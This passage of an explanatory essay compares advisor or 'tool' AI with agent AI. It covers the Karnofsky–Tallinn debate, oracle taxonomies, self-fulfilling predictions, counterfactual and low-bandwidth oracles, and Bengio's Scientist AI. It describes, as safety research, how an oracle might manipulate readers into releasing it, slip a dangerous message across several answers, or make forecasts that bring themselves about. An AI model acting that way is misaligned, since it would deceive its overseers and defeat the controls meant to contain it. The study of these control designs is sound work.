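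Tallinn then asked about competition. If several groups have advisors, each has a strong reason to reduce the time its system spends waiting for a person, and to sabotage the others. Karnofsky agreed that this pressure would exist but thought it hardly mattered. He argued that the first owner could use the advisor to develop superweapons and stop everyone else, and that even an unscrupulous owner would not want to let the AI act on its own. This answer works only if one group gets far enough ahead. If several groups are at about the same level, the one that keeps people in the process may fall behind.

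Karnofsky worried more about the user than about an accident. He thought the first reckless and unethical person to switch on such an advisor would probably win control of the world. Human judgement offers no protection in that case, because the person judging the plan wants the harm. He added that research on Friendliness would not help, since a malicious user would not apply it. Tallinn pointed out that a would-be conqueror could also destroy the world by mistake, through a bug or an ambiguous question. Other people have to provide protection from such users, by controlling access to the advisor or limiting what it will answer.

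Tallinn put the chance of the benign scenario under 10%, and probably under 1%, partly because it requires three conditions: an advisor comes first, it has no harmful side effects, and nobody uses it to build another kind of AGI. If these conditions were independent and each had a 46% chance, all three would hold about 10% of the time. Tallinn thought Karnofsky's view implied at least a 99% chance that all three would hold, which would require about 99.7% for each. The conditions are probably not independent, since developers careful enough to build an advisor would also be less likely to misuse it. Multiplying their probabilities therefore understates the scenario's likelihood, but reaching 99% would still require great confidence in all three.

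### The prediction that AI would remain advisory

Yudkowsky thought that so much software acts without human approval because involving people usually costs too much or adds too little. He thought Karnofsky had overlooked this because people mainly notice the software that interacts with them.

Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, made a broader case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Gwern predicted that AIs limited to calculation would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents, "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems" (quoted in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*). Agents save the time people spend approving each step. They can also learn more, because learning involves choices about what to try next. If the malaria advisor does not know whether local mosquitoes resist an insecticide, it has to ask the ministry to find out.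 An agent could order the test itself and learn from experience which tests are worth ordering.

For a while, chatbots seemed to support Karnofsky, since they answered questions and left people to act. In 2023, one commenter under the post credited him with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Another observed that chatbots usually interpret plain instructions with common sense. This supports Karnofsky's view that a program could work out what its user wants without any superhuman ability.

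By late 2026, AI systems were doing much more than advising. The models in Epoch's training experiment chose their own ideas, ran the tests and wrote up the results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

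Karnofsky's forecast was therefore wrong, for much the same reason he gave when he revised his views in 2016: agents had become easier to build than he expected. People will have to choose the advisor design deliberately and accept its drawbacks, although it is no less safe as a result. While the best models score 65%, employers have an obvious reason to check their work. As the scores rise, each check will catch fewer mistakes and look less worthwhile, even if the remaining mistakes are more serious. Officials may keep the formal power to approve plans but stop reading them, and approving every plan unread provides no more protection than Tallinn's master program.

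## How an advisor differs from an oracle

The minister and her staff could write the plans themselves and ask an AI only how many malaria cases each would lead to. A system built only to answer questions is called an oracle AI, or oracle, a name that LessWrong's reference article *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A plan can also be the answer to a question, so people have disagreed about whether an advisor is just a kind of oracle. Researchers have found ways to make some oracles safer, but these methods work less well when the question is what to do.

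### Advisors, question-answerers and predictors

In March 2012, two months before Karnofsky published his critique, Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute posted a taxonomy of oracles that drew on a draft by the researcher Daniel Dewey. It separates AIs that pursue a goal, such as answering questions well, from systems that have no goals and work like very powerful calculators. The calculators include Advisors, which work out what we ought to do; Question-Answerers, which answer whatever someone asks; and Predictors, which use a body of data to give probabilities for future data.

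According to the taxonomy, building an Advisor is as hard as building a Friendly AI. To answer "what ought we to do?", a machine would need either a complete formal statement of human values or a method for finding them, as well as a full theory of how to choose actions that serve those values. A Question-Answerer raises the same problem, because someone can ask it the same question. If it can answer, it is an Advisor; otherwise, it has no account of what people would consider safe, so the actions it recommends may well be unsafe.

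One commenter replied that people could ask the system for less: they could name three options and the best utility function they had found so far, and ask which option satisfied it best. The commenter doubted that people could keep doing this indefinitely, and assumed that someone had already built the system safely.

This reply works for the minister's request, which is about malaria, not everything she values. But a narrower question doesn't remove the problem, because she then has to supply the missing values herself by noticing the harm to fisheries. Another commenter thought such gaps matter less for advice than for action, since people can give good advice to a 12-year-old brother without understanding him perfectly. If the commenter's father became vastly more intelligent, the commenter would rather listen warily to his advice than give him complete power.

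### Whether Karnofsky's tool was an oracle

Karnofsky had seen people use "oracle" in two senses. Some meant an unfriendly AI that its makers keep in a box and hope to control by force. Others meant an AI with a carefully designed utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully. He thought such an AI might be as hard to design as a Friendly one. He said tool-AGI was neither, because no utility function drives it. Commenters under his post argued over which meaning was standard.

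Karnofsky had drawn the distinction less strictly a year earlier, when he called his design "a form of Oracle" in the emails that he and Tallinn published. Tallinn replied that it was either a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming, or "an oracle in disguise", which seemed safe because they were considering only narrow uses. Yudkowsky also classed it as a kind of oracle, calling it a "planning Oracle".

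The choice of name affects which dangers a designer should look for. Tallinn suspected that even a system that only answers questions has implicit goals, such as making its answers likely to be true. He proposed that anyone with a seemingly safe oracle imagine giving it an extremely hard question, such as the computer science problem of whether P equals NP, and ask what guarantees that its attempt to find the answer has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable test for people who worried that their oracle was unsafe, but he did not apply it to his own design.

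Yudkowsky had made a more general argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). Very few of the answers a system could give are correct, so it needs a process for selecting the correct ones. He counted that process as optimization toward a goal. More computing power would help the system find correct answers, so an oracle might turn everything around it into computing hardware, as Tallinn later feared.

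The argument is weak where it moves from selecting answers to seizing hardware. A route planner narrows millions of routes to one and never tries to get more memory, because it searches only routes. The argument is stronger against a system that also decides how to do its research and what resources to use.

### Asking for plans

The concern about plans is older than this dispute. In December 2005, Michael Wilson wrote on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan lets it "optimise reality to the maximum degree permitted by using you as intermediary". He thought this brought back the problem of understanding what people intend, with no direct effort to solve it. He still expected an oracle to be much easier to build than the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky had proposed, and thought careful researchers could reduce risk by using one in secret. He considered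 it hopelessly naive to make one generally available, because someone foolish would soon ask it how to build an AI that served their own goals.

Bostrom (2005) replied in *Re: Passive AI* that the goal of answering questions within simple limits seemed easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would want. For example, designers could ask the system to print the most accurate 10-page answer it can find within 5 seconds using only certain circuits and sources. He agreed that only some people should have the right to ask questions, but he presumed that unwise people who lacked an oracle would build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly.

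Bostrom's limits restrict how the oracle finds its answer. They do much less to address Wilson's concern about what happens when someone follows the answer, since a detailed plan fits easily into 10 pages.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he compared oracles with genies, sovereigns and tools, according to Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 15* (2014). A genie carries out a command, such as cutting malaria, and waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world, possibly toward long-range goals. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals. A genie might also preview what it will do, and an advisor is much like a genie that stops after the preview. Bostrom suggested that people who plan to confine an AI tightly might do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

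He did not think this made oracles clearly the safest. Each kind of system could do roughly the same work as the others, and an oracle that works as intended still leaves great power with whoever asks the questions. Grace thought a preview would help most when the system predicts that the user might object to something but is uncertain. A system that is wrong about someone's values, like Yudkowsky's program whose model of human values left out music, won't be able to identify which details to point out.

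### Predictions that make themselves true

A Predictor can influence what people do, even though it recommends nothing and so sounds the least like an advisor of the systems in Muehlhauser's taxonomy. People react to forecasts, and a forecast can come true because they heard it. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story about a machine that predicts almost anything. The worry is that a machine trained only to be accurate will learn to make self-fulfilling predictions.

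A simple model, adapted from a reader's comment on the story, shows that this can happen without any intention to influence people. Suppose a machine forecasts each month which of many similar banks will fail. When it forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors withdraw their money and the bank always fails. Of the banks it forecasts will survive, 1% fail anyway. New banks replace the failed ones, and each month the machine forecasts failure for the same share of banks as failed the month before.

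If it starts by forecasting failure for 10% of banks, then 10.9% fail: that 10% plus 1% of the other 90%. The next month it forecasts 10.9%, and slightly more fail. After 219 months it forecasts failure for about 90% of the banks. Its accuracy has risen from 99.1% to 99.9%, so anyone who judged it by its record would think it had improved.

### An oracle scored only on unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle" to remove this incentive. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, tries to maximize a reward, and has at least one possible answer that would lead people to release it.

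1. Someone asks for a number F that will become known later, such as next year's malaria cases, and the oracle gives an answer *o*.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true value of F and gives the oracle a reward that is higher the closer *o* was. One suitable reward is −(F − *o*)².
3. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down immediately. Only then do people read the answer.

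The oracle can affect its reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best answer is the value it expects F to have if its answer stays hidden. If it thinks 8,000 and 10,000 cases are equally likely in that situation, it will answer 9,000.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For that company, a published prediction would come true only if it were 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. An oracle scored on published predictions would have an incentive to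 predict 10.5, which would raise the profit by 75%.

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what will happen after publication less accurately, but it does not choose its forecast for the effects it will have. This is useful to the minister if she wants a warning. If the oracle forecasts 9,000 cases and she buys more nets in response, she will be glad that the forecast turns out too high.

The design fails if the ministry asks the oracle for a plan. After an erasure nobody has read the plan, so nobody carries it out and the automatic system has no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke made the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work gives useful information only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The ministry could have a machine carry out the hidden plan, but the oracle would then be an agent in exactly the cases that determine its reward. It would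 be safer for people to write a plan, commit to trying it in one district if an erasure occurs, and ask the oracle to forecast the result.

Even that has drawbacks. If 1% of answers are erased, the ministry must ask about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. It also can't put an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second one's answer.

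### An oracle that picks from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", lets people read every answer but limits what the answers can be. People list answers that they are confident cannot lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. Its reward depends only on that answer, so it has no incentive to spread a harmful message across several answers.

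An oracle that can only choose from a short list of answers suits advice better, because people can act on its choice and see what happens. If a minister's staff write 8 plans and the oracle picks one, its answer carries at most 3 bits of information, and it can recommend only plans that people wrote and examined. It might still pick the plan that is worst for fisheries, but it can't invent a worse one or write a misleading argument for its choice.

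Scoring the choice takes some care because the ministry normally sees the results of only the plan it adopts. Armstrong and O'Rourke addressed a similar problem, choosing which research project to fund. In their solution, the funder supports the recommended project and another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The ministry could likewise try two plans in different districts. It should not tell the staff carrying them out which plan the oracle recommended, because they might work harder on that plan and make the oracle's answer come true.

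The drawback of this safety is that the oracle can't give the minister a plan that nobody on her staff thought of. She might try to get one by asking a separate yes-or-no question about spraying in each of 20 districts. Each answer looks harmless, but together they pick one of 1,048,576 possible plans, and nobody has examined that plan in advance. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that several oracles could combine safe answers into a dangerous message in this way. They recommended checking each answer before asking for the next. If each check took one rainy season, the minister would wait 20 seasons for her plan.

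### Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that an oracle pursues a reward, and they limited what it could gain. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues instead proposed training a system that has no goals, called "Scientist AI". They intended it to help with research, including on how to build smarter AI safely, and to check the actions of AI agents. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that developers can turn growing ability into better theories and forecasts instead of open-ended action.

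The main component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives a more formal account. Before training, software separates what people have claimed from what has been directly measured or proved. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), if a company says its product is safe, the data record only that the company said so. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope this separation will stop the Predictor from adopting the goals and biases of the people whose writing it learns from.

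Training then moves the Predictor toward the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and a fixed set of data. The consequences of using a prediction never affect the training. This prevents the drift in the bank example, though the drift could return if developers retrained the system on data that included the effects of its own forecasts.

Ordinary code, which Bengio and colleagues call a scaffold, controls which questions go to the Predictor and which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold also has the Predictor estimate how likely the answer is to cause particular harms. Suppose the odds of harm are 1 to 1,000 if the system gives no answer and 1 to 100 if it does. If the designers allow an answer to at most double the odds, the system withholds this one because it would multiply them by ten.

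Bengio and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous despite this check. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible Predictors do this and that nothing in the training favours them. The result depends on that argument and on a data-labelling method for which they have specified only the requirements. It does not cover ordinary mistakes or deliberate misuse. The check also covers only specified harms, so it would not protect the fisheries unless someone had included them. *AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the Predictor.

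A programmer could turn these parts into an advisor with a scaffold that generates plans, uses the Predictor to forecast what each would lead to, and reports the best one. This is Karnofsky's loop with the Predictor as its prediction function. Tallinn thought every problem could be hidden in that function. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to trust the Predictor, but they also state that their guarantees do not stop people from using it inside an agent.

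### Whether following a plan makes its source an agent

Some critics argue that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on what it tells them. In one online discussion, a defender of oracles replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on what people will do next.

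When the minister asks how many cases to expect if her ministry sprays, a truthful oracle answers 15,000 whether she favours spraying or is about to cancel it. An agent with the goal of reducing cases would instead give whichever figure made her most likely to spray.

The same defender accepted that people could get more agency out of an oracle by asking it for plans or connecting it to software like Tallinn's master program. He thought plans were much less worrying than the software. The other participant found this plausible but not certain, and asked about a person who requests code for a robot and installs it without changes.

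Honest forecasts do not settle that case, because searching for a plan selects for results in the world even if every forecast is true. People do most of the selecting if the Predictor only forecasts the results of 8 plans that the minister's staff wrote, but very little of it if a scaffold uses the same Predictor to search a trillion plans.
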